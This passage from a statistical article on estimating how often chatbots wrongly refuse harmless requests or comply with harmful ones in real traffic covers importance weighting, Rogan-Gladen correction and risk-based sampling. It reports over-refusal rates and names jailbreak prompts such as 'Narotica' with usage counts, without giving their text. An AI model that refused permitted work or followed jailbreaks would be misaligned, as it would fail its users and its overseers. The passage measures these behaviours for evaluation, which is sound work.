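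Suppose again that the tester chose the prompts in category B because the previous model had refused them, and that this model refused a fifth of real requests in B. The measured rate of 8% then applies only to that fifth. The tester would need fresh prompts for the rest. If the new model refused 0.5% of those, the rate for the whole of B would be

0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 2%.

This works only if the category comes from the previous model's answers alone. Truong and colleagues averaged over ten models, including the one under evaluation. In a safety test, a model's own refusals would then affect which of its prompts count as hard.

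### Language, length and product

English accounts for 53% of the messages in WildChat, Chinese for 13%, and Russian for 12%. An English-only test doesn't measure the model's behavior on the other 47%, so the tester has to assume that the model behaves the same way in every language. The classifier also needs checking in each language. Egal and Taskin note that mixing languages in one message, as many Arabic speakers do with English, can make classifiers less accurate.

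Writing style can affect results even within one language. Truong and colleagues tested prompts written in the styles of invented people. Between the styles that gave the best results and those that gave the worst, the accuracy of Qwen-3-32B, an open-weight model, fell from 78% to 73% on common-sense questions and from 18% to 12% on coding tasks. The study did not measure refusals, and the styles were imitations by a language model. Still, tidily written prompts may get a different refusal rate from hurried messages with the same content.

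Conversation length is easy to measure, but few tests vary it. Yu and colleagues found that 143 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed (68%) use isolated single-turn interactions. In WildChat, about 41% of conversations have more than one turn and 3.7% have more than ten. Because the average conversation has 2.52 turns and each of these long ones has at least 11, the long ones account for at least 16% of all turns. A tester who measures refusals per request but weights them by share of conversations would therefore give long conversations too little weight.

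The product can change which requests count as harmless. Goh and colleagues exempt a biology tutor from tests about medical advice because it is supposed to answer medical questions. They would expect a chatbot that handles refunds to avoid discussing self-harm, even if it could reply safely and sympathetically. When they ran the same safety tests on two public-facing chatbots, the responses differed notably because the chatbots had different configurations and contexts.

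Ordinary traffic also varies between products. Classification and information extraction make up about 63% of requests on T-Tech's internal platform, whereas writing help dominates in WildChat. A developer with several products may therefore do better with a separate estimate for each than with one set of categories for all of them.

### A published example with mismatched categories

The best-known attempt to combine a public safety benchmark with public traffic data breaks several of these rules. Yu and colleagues took refusal rates for 20 models from AIR-Bench and multiplied the share of prompts that each model did not refuse by how common the topic is in WildChat:

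calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Yu and colleagues used prevalences of 0.05% for self-harm, 0.14% for hate, 0.79% for violence and 5.93% for sexual content. Multiplying each prevalence by a model's non-refusal rate in that category gives one term of a post-stratified harmful compliance rate, with non-refusal used as a proxy for harmful compliance. The models, including Claude 3 and GPT-4 Turbo, date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are useful for demonstrating the method, not as a guide to current systems. Yu and colleagues also say that they are not trying to estimate risk precisely.

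The arithmetic supports their main point. Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of the prompts about sexual content and 84.8% of those about violence, so the benchmark results are similar. Multiplying each rate by the category's share of user messages gives 1.15% and 0.12% of messages, almost a tenfold difference.

In the version of the paper that also tests models from 2026, the short table illustrating this in the main text swaps the two topics' refusal rates and products. It lists a calibrated frequency of 1.15% for violence, which is impossible because only 0.79% of messages concern violence. The appendix, which has the full results for all 20 models, lists these figures under the correct topics.

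Yu and colleagues also say that their calculation "preserves model rankings". It does within each topic, because it multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number, but it does not preserve the ranking by total. The table below gives that total, the sum of the four products, for the seven models with the highest overall refusal rates on the benchmark.

| Model | Overall refusal rate | Rank among 20 | Sum of the four products | Rank by lowest sum |
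|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 84.7% | 1 | 1.16% | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84.4% | 2 | 2.00% | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.8% | 3 | 1.97% | 4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82.7% | 4 | 1.28% | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.4% | 5 | 2.05% | 6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 71.9% | 6 | 2.34% | 7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.9% | 7 | 1.37% | 3 |

Llama 3 8B moves from seventh place to third, and Claude 3 Opus drops from second to fifth. Part of the change comes from the choice of topics rather than the traffic weights. The overall refusal rate covers all of AIR-Bench, and on a plain average of just these four topics, Haiku already beats Opus, by 89.6% to 85.1%. The weights explain why Llama overtakes Opus. Llama's plain average is lower, at 82.9%, but it refuses more of the prompts about sexual content, the topic that dominates the traffic.

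Adding the products assumes that the topics do not overlap, and WildChat's flags probably do. Even with overlap, Opus would still do worse than Llama, because its figure for sexual content alone is 1.85%, which is more than Llama's total for all four topics.

More seriously, the two factors describe different requests. Zeng and colleagues wrote every AIR-Bench prompt so that a human reader would recognise a risky intention, and their categories for sexual content include non-consensual nudity. The prevalences measure how often WildChat messages contain sexual, violent or similar content, whatever the user wanted. A novelist's battle scene may be flagged for violence, and a message from someone struggling with self-harm may be flagged for self-harm, but refusing either could be wrong. A politely worded request for a phishing email contains none of the flagged kinds of content, although most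 policies would require the model to refuse it.

This mismatch could undo the main finding. Suppose that only a tenth of the messages flagged as sexual ask for something the model should refuse, while all of the messages flagged as violent do. Haiku's figure for sexual content would then fall from 1.15% to 0.115%, slightly below its figure for violence.

There are smaller mismatches as well. AIR-Bench counts only clear refusals, so an evasive answer that gives no help adds to a model's calibrated frequency. Yu and colleagues match WildChat's 0.14% share for hate to a topic they call "hate/toxicity". They leave out harassment, which would fit that label and is five times as common, at 0.70%. Their shares come from chats up to May 2024, but a later release of WildChat, used in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), runs to July 2025.

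Yu and colleagues separately estimate a chatbot operator's yearly liability for copyright infringement. They multiply GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6% failure rate on copyright requests inside jailbreak prompts by the roughly 1% of traffic that contains such prompts. But that 1% covers jailbreaks for any purpose. It comes from Zhao and colleagues' counts of how often seven well-known jailbreak prompts were used, and three of them, with names like "Narotica" and "EroticaChan", account for about two-thirds of the uses. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the share of jailbreaks aimed at copyrighted material is unknown and that the 1% figure probably overstates it.

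Their test of 2026 models, on teenagers' conversations about mental health, has a similar weakness because it takes the share of each problem from a survey of American high-school students. A teenager who has attempted suicide may never mention it to a chatbot, while another may ask repeatedly on behalf of a friend. The test estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm in conversations about suicide attempts is about 14 times Claude Sonnet 5's, even though both models gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. Most of that gap comes from the assumption that ChatGPT reaches 59% of teenagers and Claude 3%.

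## Estimating the request mix

The invented example gave the traffic shares, from 95% for ordinary harmless requests down to 0.05% for harmful requests with an attempt to get round the rules. A real tester has to estimate them. The tester decides what to count, draws a random sample of traffic, labels each request by category, and computes each share with an interval around it. This is routine for large categories, but for rare ones even a small labelling error rate can exceed the share itself.

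### Messages, conversations or users

The same traffic gives different shares depending on whether the tester counts messages, conversations or users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of the users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that only 0.01% of messages did. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% and 0.03%. The user shares are higher because a single message is enough to count a user, and most of that user's other messages may be about something else. (OpenAI's figures for suicide, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, are harder to compare. The first covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the second includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.)

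Each category's share of requests should use the same unit as its refusal rate. Safety tests usually measure one answer per prompt, so the share should be counted in user messages. Using 0.07% for a category whose correct share is 0.01% would give it seven times too much weight.

Counting messages gives heavy users more influence, which is right if the aim is to predict how often refusals happen. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The average was 162 conversations per person, but the median was 60. A rare category can depend on very few people. Zhao and colleagues found the jailbreak prompt "Narotica" 3,903 times in WildChat, sent by 211 users. An interval for the category's share that treats those messages as independent will be too narrow, because the share could change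 noticeably if a few of those users left.

Labelling whole conversations is cheaper than labelling each message. To limit costs, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella assigned each conversation one topic based on its first five exchanges. That is reasonable for their purpose, but in a safety test it would overlook a harmful request made after the fifth exchange.

### Drawing the sample

Developers can sample their own logs. In the simplest design, every user message in a chosen period has the same chance of selection. If a tester instead picks conversations at random and takes one message from each, a message in a 20-message conversation is a twentieth as likely to be selected as a message that stands alone, so the tester has to give it 20 times the weight. Spreading the sample evenly over time also makes the chances unequal. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) drew about 1,000 conversations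 from each day of a six-month period on Microsoft's Bing Copilot. This covers the period well but makes conversations on quiet days more likely to be selected than those on busy days.

If a share w comes from n independent messages, its standard error is

√(w(1 − w)/n).

In a sample of 10,000 messages from the invented traffic, about 450 would be in category B, a share of 4.5% with a 95% interval of about 0.4 percentage points either way. About five would be in category D, a share of 0.05% with a 95% interval from 0.016% to 0.117%. The tester would need about 192,000 correctly labelled messages to estimate D's share to within a fifth of its value.

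### What outsiders can learn from public chats

Researchers outside the companies mostly rely on public collections such as WildChat. Zhao and colleagues built it by offering two free chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Users needed no account but had to agree twice to have their chats collected and published. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers collected about a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. The largest shares of these addresses were in the United States (21.6%), Russia (15.6%) and China (10.0%).

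The topic shares come from a much smaller sample. Zhao and colleagues ran a classifier on 1,000 conversations and reported results for the opening messages of those in English. The 61.9% share for writing help therefore has a margin of error of at least three points, and it leaves out the many users who wrote in other languages. The toxicity shares depend on how a tester combines the results of the study's two toxicity classifiers. Messages flagged by at least one classifier made up 10.46% of users' messages, almost three times the share flagged by both.

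A bigger problem is that WildChat's users may differ from a product's users. Zhao and colleagues warn that many users probably work in IT, that people shared the link on several Reddit forums, and that anonymity may have attracted people who wanted toxic content. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 6.05% of users' messages in WildChat, but only 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 0.16% in ShareGPT. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site where people compare chatbots, and ShareGPT consists of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. These figures don't show which collection, if any, has the same proportion of harmful requests as a given product.

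The newer WildChat release cannot settle what share of user requests is harmful. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) reports that the public version was filtered for toxicity and contains about 3.2 million of the original 4.8 million conversations. The share of harmful requests in it would therefore depend mostly on the filter.

WildChat's harmless traffic is unusual too. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with Bing Copilot and found that its users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. They ended their main analysis before September 2024 because huge numbers of prompts late in the collection period were built from identical templates, which looked more like automated use than conversation. Over the periods they studied, requests to generate text rose from 22.8% to 55.3% in WildChat but only from 6.1% to 11.6% on Copilot. Simple factual lookups fell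 from 62.4% to 49.2% of Copilot use in six months, so even a good estimate of the mix goes out of date.

Location also matters. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared English prompts within WildChat using MAUVE, a similarity score where values near zero mean the sets of text are very different. The average score was 0.54 between earlier and later prompts, and 0.05 between prompts from different places. A company that launches its assistant in a new country should therefore be wary of reusing request shares it estimated elsewhere.

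More recent collections also have selection problems. *ShareChat* (2025) has more than 140,000 conversations that users of five chatbots made public, but only 946 are with Claude. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited people through a site for paid online tasks and asked them to share their whole chat history. People with something to hide were probably less likely to agree.

### Published usage shares

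AI companies also publish statistics on how people use their products. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a representative sample of conversations and found that nearly 80% were for practical guidance, seeking information or writing. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, an article about the study, puts writing at 28.1%, less than half its share in WildChat, though the two studies define writing differently. OpenAI now updates such figures regularly, and its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026.

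These statistics cover ordinary use much better than any public collection, but they don't supply the shares a safety test needs. Their categories describe topics and purposes, so a threatening letter and a cover letter can both count as writing. *Signals individual data* also excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding product. In the February report introducing the series, OpenAI (2026) said it also excludes users who give their age as under 18 or have opted out of training on their data. To protect privacy, OpenAI withholds figures for small groups and adds random noise to the rest. Both measures affect small categories the most.

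A tester can still use these figures to check whether category A in the test resembles ordinary traffic. Someone with access to the logs has to label requests by harm to estimate the shares of B, C and D.

### When false alarms outnumber real cases

Suppose that a labeller, here an automatic classifier, sorts the invented traffic into harmful and harmless. It catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Harmful requests make up 0.5% of the traffic, so the labeller flags

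0.005 × 90% + 0.995 × 1% = 1.445%

of all requests, nearly three times the true share. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags 450 of the 500 harmful ones and 995 of the 99,500 harmless ones. A larger sample would only make the tester more confident in the wrong number.

Catching every harmful request would not help, because the apparent share would rise to 1.495%. Halving the false alarms would bring it down to about 0.95%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about Pinterest. When 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a labeller that wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will be wrong about roughly half of what it flags.

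### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the tester knows the labeller's error rates, simple algebra recovers the true share. Write a for the apparent share, s for the proportion of harmful requests that the labeller catches (its sensitivity) and f for the proportion of harmless requests that it wrongly flags (its false positive rate). Then a = sw + f(1 − w), and solving for the true share w gives

w = (a − f) / (s − f).

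Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the invented case, the correction gives (1.445% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.445/89 = 0.5%, which is the true share.

The tester also has to estimate s and f, and a small error in f causes a large error in w because the correction subtracts two numbers of similar size. Suppose people check 1,000 harmless requests and find that the labeller wrongly flagged ten. The estimate of f is then 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The corrected share is 1.06% if f is 0.5%, but negative if f is 1.8%.

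Dobi and colleagues give an approximate formula for the variance of the corrected share:

Var(w) ≈ [Var(a) + w² Var(s) + (1 − w)² Var(f)] / (s − f)²

When w is small, the error in s hardly matters because w² multiplies its variance, while the error in f counts almost in full. Suppose the tester labels 100,000 requests automatically and checks the labeller on 200 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones. The standard error of the corrected share is then 0.35 percentage points, and uncertainty about f accounts for over 98% of the variance. To reduce f's contribution to the standard error to 0.05 points, people would have to check about 50,000 harmless requests. If they labelled 50,000 random requests instead, they could estimate the harmful share directly with a standard error of about 0.03 points, so the correction is hardly worth making for a category this rare and a labeller this error-prone.

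The correction divides by the difference between s and f, so it becomes unstable when the labeller is weak and the two are close, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. If the labeller flags nothing, there is nothing to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that flagged nothing when checking a company's AI agents for faults, and concludes that only independent human labels could bound the true rate. It also warns against measuring sensitivity on one unit, such as whole conversations, and applying it to another, such as messages.

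The interval around a corrected share should include the uncertainty in the error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows one way to do this. It uses GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers make similar points, and corrects the share of similar pairs. Its bootstrap redraws the papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new values of s and f and recomputing the corrected share. When the apparent share is lower than the false positive rate, the study sets the corrected share to zero. The category may still be present in that case, but the labeller cannot detect it at its true level.

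The correction also assumes that the labeller's error rates apply to the traffic being studied, so Dobi and colleagues have people check a subset of the same sample to measure them. OpenAI designed its Signals statistics to be produced without people reading private conversations. A developer with the same rule for its safety data would have to check the labeller on other conversations, such as public ones, and assume that it has the same error rates on private ones.

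### Several categories at once

With more than two categories, the tester also needs to know which wrong categories the labeller puts requests in. A table called a confusion matrix records this. The one below breaks down the errors of the same hypothetical labeller, per 100,000 requests.

| True category (invented example) | Labelled A | Labelled B | Labelled C | Labelled D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
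| A: ordinary harmless | 93,100 | 1,805 | 95 | 0 | 95,000 |
| B: harmless but risky-looking | 450 | 3,150 | 720 | 180 | 4,500 |
| C: plainly harmful | 9 | 36 | 387 | 18 | 450 |
| D: harmful, with an attempt to get round the rules | 2 | 3 | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 93,561 | 4,994 | 1,217 | 228 | 100,000 |

The labeller still flags 1,445 requests as harmful, and 900 of the 995 false alarms come from category B. Category D looks more than four times as common as it is, mainly because the labeller puts 4% of B in D.

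To correct the shares, the tester divides each row by its total, which gives the chance that a request from each true category receives each label. For example, the labeller puts 70% of B in B, 10% in A, 16% in C and 4% in D. Each apparent share is then a weighted sum of the true shares. For D,

apparent share of D = 0 × w_A + 0.04 × w_B + 0.04 × w_C + 0.60 × w_D.

Each label gives one such equation, so four equations determine the four true shares. In matrix form, a = Mw and w = M⁻¹a, where each column of M holds the chances for one true category. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that with two categories this gives the Rogan-Gladen formula. In the invented case, w = M⁻¹a returns the original shares of 95%, 4.5%, 0.45% and 0.05%.

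This version is just as fragile. If the tester estimates that the labeller puts 5% of B into D and 69% into B, when the true rates are 4% and 70%, the corrected share of D becomes negative. An error of that size is quite likely even if the tester checks 500 requests from B, since the standard error with that sample is about 0.9 points. The tester should check far more requests from B than its share of traffic suggests, because most of the requests wrongly labelled D come from B.

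### Sampling by risk score

For rare categories, it is better to use the classifier only to choose which requests people should examine. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) does something similar to find documented pregnancies in police crash reports. It warns that the Rogan-Gladen correction becomes meaningless for cases as rare as one in a thousand, so it applies the correction only to reports that have passed a first filter, 78% of which are real cases. But to find out how many cases the filter missed, the tester must also sample requests that it did not select.

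Suppose that a developer has a million requests from the invented traffic and can afford to have people label 10,000, which they do without error. The classifier flags 14,450 requests, of which 4,500 are harmful. Another 500 harmful requests are among the 985,550 that it does not flag. The developer draws 2,000 requests at random from the flagged group and 8,000 from the rest. Each flagged request in the sample then stands for 7.2 requests (14,450 divided by 2,000), and each unflagged one for 123. On average, the labels would reveal about 623 harmful requests in the first group and four in the second, so the estimate is

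(623 × 7.225 + 4 × 123.2) / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.5%.

The Horvitz-Thompson method weights each sampled request by the inverse of its probability of selection. The classifier's errors no longer bias the result, because every request had a known chance of selection and a person categorized each one sampled. The standard error is about 0.03 percentage points, compared with 0.07 for 10,000 requests drawn completely at random. Sampling completely at random would need about 60,000 labels to be as precise.

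The group that looks safe gets most of the labels because it is so large that it causes most of the remaining uncertainty. If the developer happened to find eight harmful requests there instead of four, the estimate would rise from 0.50% to 0.55%.

Dobi and colleagues use a continuous version of this design at Pinterest to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks a given policy. It has run daily for over a year. Each item's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its views that day times a risk score from Pinterest's safety models, with a small constant added to the score so that even items with very low scores can be selected. A language model labels the sampled items, people check some of its labels, and the estimate weights each item by the inverse of its selection probability. For a chat log, the score would not need to be multiplied by views, since each request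 occurs once.

Using the risk score raised the proportion of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. Pinterest keeps the violation rates confidential, so outsiders cannot check the estimates. Dobi and colleagues instead tested the method's precision on 300,000 simulated items, of which about 0.5% broke the policy. With 10,000 labels, using the score raised the violating share of the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the 95% interval about 46% narrower.

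Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. When Dobi and colleagues raised the score to the fourth power, violating items made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score because the few low-scoring items in the sample carried very large weights. The effective sample size, meaning the number of equally weighted items that would give the same precision, fell to about 1% of the actual number. A less accurate risk score had a much smaller effect. In the simulation, it left the estimates essentially unbiased and widened the interval by 27% to 63%.

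Risk-scored sampling does not remove errors in the final labels. Dobi and colleagues use a language model to assign most of these labels, so they track its false positives. As a rule of thumb, they apply the Rogan-Gladen correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share. For category D, which makes up 0.05% of traffic, that threshold would be a false positive rate of one in 20,000.

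## Weighting single prompts when categories are too coarse

When category B mixed questions about computer processes and doses of medicine in the wrong proportions, the post-stratified rate was 550 wrongful refusals per 100,000 requests instead of 1,360. A tester would think of splitting B only after noticing that the two kinds of question differ. The alternative is to give each prompt its own weight, based on how common similar prompts are in real traffic.

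### The importance weight

Write d(z) for the probability that a randomly chosen real request is prompt z, and t(z) for the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt is z. The importance weight is

g(z) = d(z) / t(z).

A prompt that is twice as common in deployment as in the test has a weight of 2, so its result counts twice. Let yᵢ be 1 if the model refused test prompt i and 0 if it did not. The weighted refusal rate is then (1/N) Σ g(zᵢ)yᵢ, where N is the number of test prompts and g(zᵢ) is the weight of prompt i.

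Post-stratification is the special case where only the category matters. Suppose that, within category k, each prompt has the same chance c(z) of turning up in the test as in traffic. Then

g(z) = wₖc(z) / [(nₖ/N)c(z)] = wₖ / (nₖ/N), and

(1/N) Σ g(zᵢ)yᵢ = (1/N) Σₖ (wₖN/nₖ)xₖ = Σₖ wₖ(xₖ/nₖ),

which is the post-stratified rate. Every prompt in B has a weight of 0.18 under this rule (4.5% divided by 25%).

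Separate weights correct the error in B. Questions about processes make up 0.9% of the invented traffic and 20% of the test, so their weight is 0.045. Questions about medicine make up 3.6% of traffic and 5% of the test, so theirs is 0.72. The model refused eight of the former and 32 of the latter, and

(8 × 0.045 + 32 × 0.72) / 2,000 = 1.17%.

That is 1,170 wrongful refusals per 100,000 requests. Adding the 190 from category A gives the correct total of 1,360.

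Machine-learning researchers call this problem covariate shift. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) defines it as a change in the distribution of inputs while the relation between input and output stays the same, and traces the weighting remedy to a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira. For a safety test, this means the model must be as likely to refuse a given prompt in real use as in the test, which is the same-rate assumption applied to prompts instead of categories.

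Weighting single prompts in principle requires a weaker assumption than weighting categories, because the same prompt under the same conditions should get the same treatment anywhere. But most real requests occur only once, so a tester can't count how often each exact text appears and has to base the weights on features of the text, such as its topic, language and length. This assumes that prompts with the same features have the same average refusal rate in the test and in traffic. Weighting therefore can't correct for unusually hard test prompts unless the features capture their difficulty.

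### Learning the weights with a classifier

Estimating d(z) and t(z) separately is very hard for text, but the tester needs only their ratio, which an ordinary classifier can supply. The tester mixes the N test prompts with M real requests and trains the classifier to predict which of the two sets each text came from. Write h(z) for the predicted probability that z came from traffic. By Bayes' rule, the odds are

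h(z) / (1 − h(z)) = M d(z) / (N t(z)), so g(z) = (N/M) × h(z) / (1 − h(z)).

The factor N/M corrects for the sizes of the two sets. Suppose the tester collects 20,000 requests from the invented traffic. About 720 of them will be the medicine questions from category B, compared with 100 in the test, so a good classifier gives such a question a 720/820, or 88%, probability of coming from traffic. The odds are 7.2, and multiplying by N/M, which is 2,000/20,000, gives the weight of 0.72. Without the correction, every weight would be ten times too large.

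The classifier's probabilities have to be accurate, which is a stricter requirement than sorting most texts correctly. A classifier that has memorised the test prompts will give each one a probability near one of coming from the test set, and so a weight near zero. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) guards against this by splitting the data into parts and weighting each part with a classifier trained on the others. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) also addresses overconfident classifiers, and one of its remedies, "flattening", shrinks the differences between weights.

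Small errors in h, the classifier's probability that a text came from traffic, matter most when h is close to 1. Raising h from 50% to 51% moves the odds from 1 to 1.04, but raising it from 98% to 99% moves them from 49 to 99. According to *Locally Optimized Random Forests* (2019), the variance of the weight grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − h).

A classifier will also use differences between test prompts and real requests that have nothing to do with refusals. If the test prompts are neatly written and real requests are full of typos, the few test prompts with typos will get very large weights. The estimate may still be right on average, but it will depend on those few prompts. It is safer to give the classifier only features that could plausibly affect refusals.

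Rare categories remain a problem. The 20,000 real requests would include only about ten from category D, so the weights of all 400 test prompts in D would be estimated from those ten. Sampling traffic by risk score would supply more examples, but the classifier's training would then need to weight each request by the inverse of its probability of selection.

### Plain and self-normalised estimates

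The weighted rate above, which divides by the number of prompts, is the plain estimator. If the weights are right, it is unbiased because t(z) cancels out of its expected value:

Σ t(z) × [d(z)/t(z)] × p(z) = Σ d(z)p(z) = R,

where p(z) is the model's chance of refusing prompt z and R is the refusal rate in deployment. For independently drawn prompts, its variance is

(1/N) × [E(g²y) − R²],

where E means the average over all the prompts the test could have drawn. Because the weight is squared, large weights are costly. Suppose that R is 1% and every refused prompt has a weight of 1. A test of 2,000 prompts then has a standard error of 0.22 percentage points. If every refused prompt has a weight of 20 instead, the standard error is a full point, as large as the rate itself, since such a test would contain only one refusal on average.

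The self-normalised estimator divides by the sum of the weights:

Σ g(zᵢ)yᵢ / Σ g(zᵢ).

The estimate has a small bias because it is a ratio of two random sums. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N, faster than the standard error, so it rarely matters in a large test. The variance is approximately (1/N) × E[g²(y − R)²].

In return, the self-normalised estimate always lies between 0% and 100%. If a model refused every prompt, the self-normalised estimate of its refusal rate would be 100%, while the plain estimate would equal the average weight, which might be 80% or 130%. Any constant factor in the weights also cancels, so the tester can skip the N/M correction. For rare outcomes such as harmful compliance, the two estimators usually have similar variances. In post-stratification, the two estimators are identical because the weights add up to N.

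### Requests that the test lacks

Weights can only change how much the existing prompts count. If a kind of request occurs in traffic but never in the test, its t(z) is zero and it has no finite weight. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) says the weight should be infinity. Every kind of real request must therefore have some chance of appearing in the test. This requirement, called common support, extends the earlier one that the test cover every category. For example, category D of a test could have plenty of film dialogue but no requests written in code, and no weight on the dialogue would show how the model handles the code.

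Even a test with no failures sets no upper limit on the rate of harm in deployment unless some assumption links the test to the traffic, as Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from the company lab APIsec Research Labs. The model could fail only on requests that make up a tiny part of the test but nearly all of the traffic.

Kaur also compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Measured with embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.19 to one another and 0.055 to the real queries. A gap is unsurprising because the benchmarks contain only harmful prompts, while the real queries are mostly ordinary chats. Kaur notes that the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks, but knows of no large public collection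 of attack traffic that could be used to check this.

When a test is missing some kinds of request, the plain estimator can be too low and the self-normalised estimator far too high. Suppose the invented test had no prompts in category A. The other three categories make up 5% of traffic, so the average weight would be 0.05. The plain estimator counts the missing 95% as requests that the model never refuses and gives 0.83%, compared with the correct rate of 1.02%. The self-normalised estimator rescales the other three shares to 100% and gives the 16.7% calculated earlier. An average weight well below 1 can therefore be a sign of missing requests, though an overconfident classifier can also cause it. Testers who report only the self-normalised rate will not see this sign.

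The classifier can also help find gaps in the test. The real requests it most confidently labels as traffic are the least like anything in the test, so reading a sample of them shows what kinds of prompt to add.

### Trimming large weights

When the weights are finite but a few are very large, many analysts cap them. This reduces the variance but biases the estimate toward the test mix. In the invented example, capping the category weights at 1 would cut the weight of each prompt in A from 3.8 to 1 and leave the other weights unchanged. The self-normalised refusal rate would rise from 1.02% to 2.9%, because the model almost never refuses requests in A. With a low enough cap, all the weights would be equal and the estimate would return to the pooled rate of 46.15%.

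Theory somewhat supports trimming but offers little help in choosing the cap. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) proves that weights learned by a classifier can work after suitable trimming. Its upper bound on the number of samples needed grows with the eighth power of the precision, so halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by 256. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* calls for fixing the trimming rule in advance and reporting it. Otherwise, a tester could try several caps and keep the one that gives the result they prefer.

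Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, used trimmed weights to predict a model's score on one set of programming tasks from its results on another. One set had 1,140 prompts from BigCodeBench, and the other had 992 from HumanEval and the seven parts of EvoEval. Their results cover only capability. To weight each prompt, they fitted a probability model to the embeddings of each set and divided one probability by the other, rather than training a classifier. They trimmed the weights by capping them at the 90th percentile, and also self-normalised them.

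Shi and colleagues predicted how closely code generated by four CodeLlama models would match reference solutions. Their average error was 1.1 points on a 100-point scale, and the largest was 1.9. However, the two sets were probably similar to begin with. Several of the methods they used for comparison were wrong by the same amount in both directions, for example 3.4 points too low when predicting one set and 3.4 too high when predicting the other. This happens when a method uses one set's unweighted average as its prediction for the other. Those methods had an average error of about 1.7 points, so the weights seem to have removed only about a third of a small gap. In the invented example, by contrast, weighting has to take the refusal rate from 46% to 1%.

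The method also depended on large sets and a good cap. With random samples of 100 prompts from each set, errors reached 17 points. On the full sets, other caps gave errors of up to about five points. Shi and colleagues chose their cap after comparing predictions with the true scores, which a tester forecasting deployment does not have. They see extreme weights as a sign that the sets overlap too little, and recommend adding more varied prompts or evaluating the affected ones directly.

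### Raking to separate totals

Post-stratifying on language and topic together requires the total for each combination of the two. A tester who knows only the separate totals can instead use raking, which Deming and Stephan introduced in 1940, to find weights that match both sets of totals.

Another invented test has 1,000 harmless prompts. English prompts make up 64% of the test and 60% of traffic, and medical prompts make up 35% of the test and 10% of traffic. The tester first scales the English prompts to 60% of the total and the others to 40%, then scales the medical prompts to 10% and the rest to 90%. The second step moves English to 62.8%, so the tester repeats both steps until the shares stop changing.

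| Kind of prompt (invented example) | Test prompts | Test share | Raked share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, medicine | 200 | 20% | 5% | 0.25 |
| English, other topics | 440 | 44% | 55% | 1.25 |
| Other languages, medicine | 150 | 15% | 5% | 0.33 |
| Other languages, other topics | 210 | 21% | 35% | 1.67 |

Many other sets of shares would also match the totals. Raking picks the one that preserves the association between language and topic in the sample (Si and Zhou, 2019, *Bayes-raking*). In a survey, that association is at least evidence about the population, but in a safety test it mostly reflects how many prompts of each kind the author chose to write.

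Suppose non-English medical questions really make up 8% of traffic and English ones 2%, with the same separate totals as before. If the model refuses 20% of non-English medical questions and 1% of everything else, the raked estimate of the refusal rate is 1.95%, while the true rate is 2.52%.

Si and Zhou note that raking may also never converge when some combinations are empty or the variables are strongly correlated, and that trimming the weights afterwards breaks the match to the known totals. Their Bayesian method can treat those totals as approximate and carries the uncertainty through to the final estimate. In their simulations, it did about as well as raking with large samples and better when many combinations had few or no cases.

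### Doubly robust estimation

Another way to estimate the deployment rate is to predict it. The tester trains a model on the test results to predict the chance of refusal from a prompt's features, then averages its predictions over real requests. This avoids large weights but depends on the predictions being right. Doubly robust estimation combines the two approaches. Write m(z) for the predicted chance of refusal. The estimate is

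(average of m over M real requests) + (1/N) Σ g(zᵢ)[yᵢ − m(zᵢ)].

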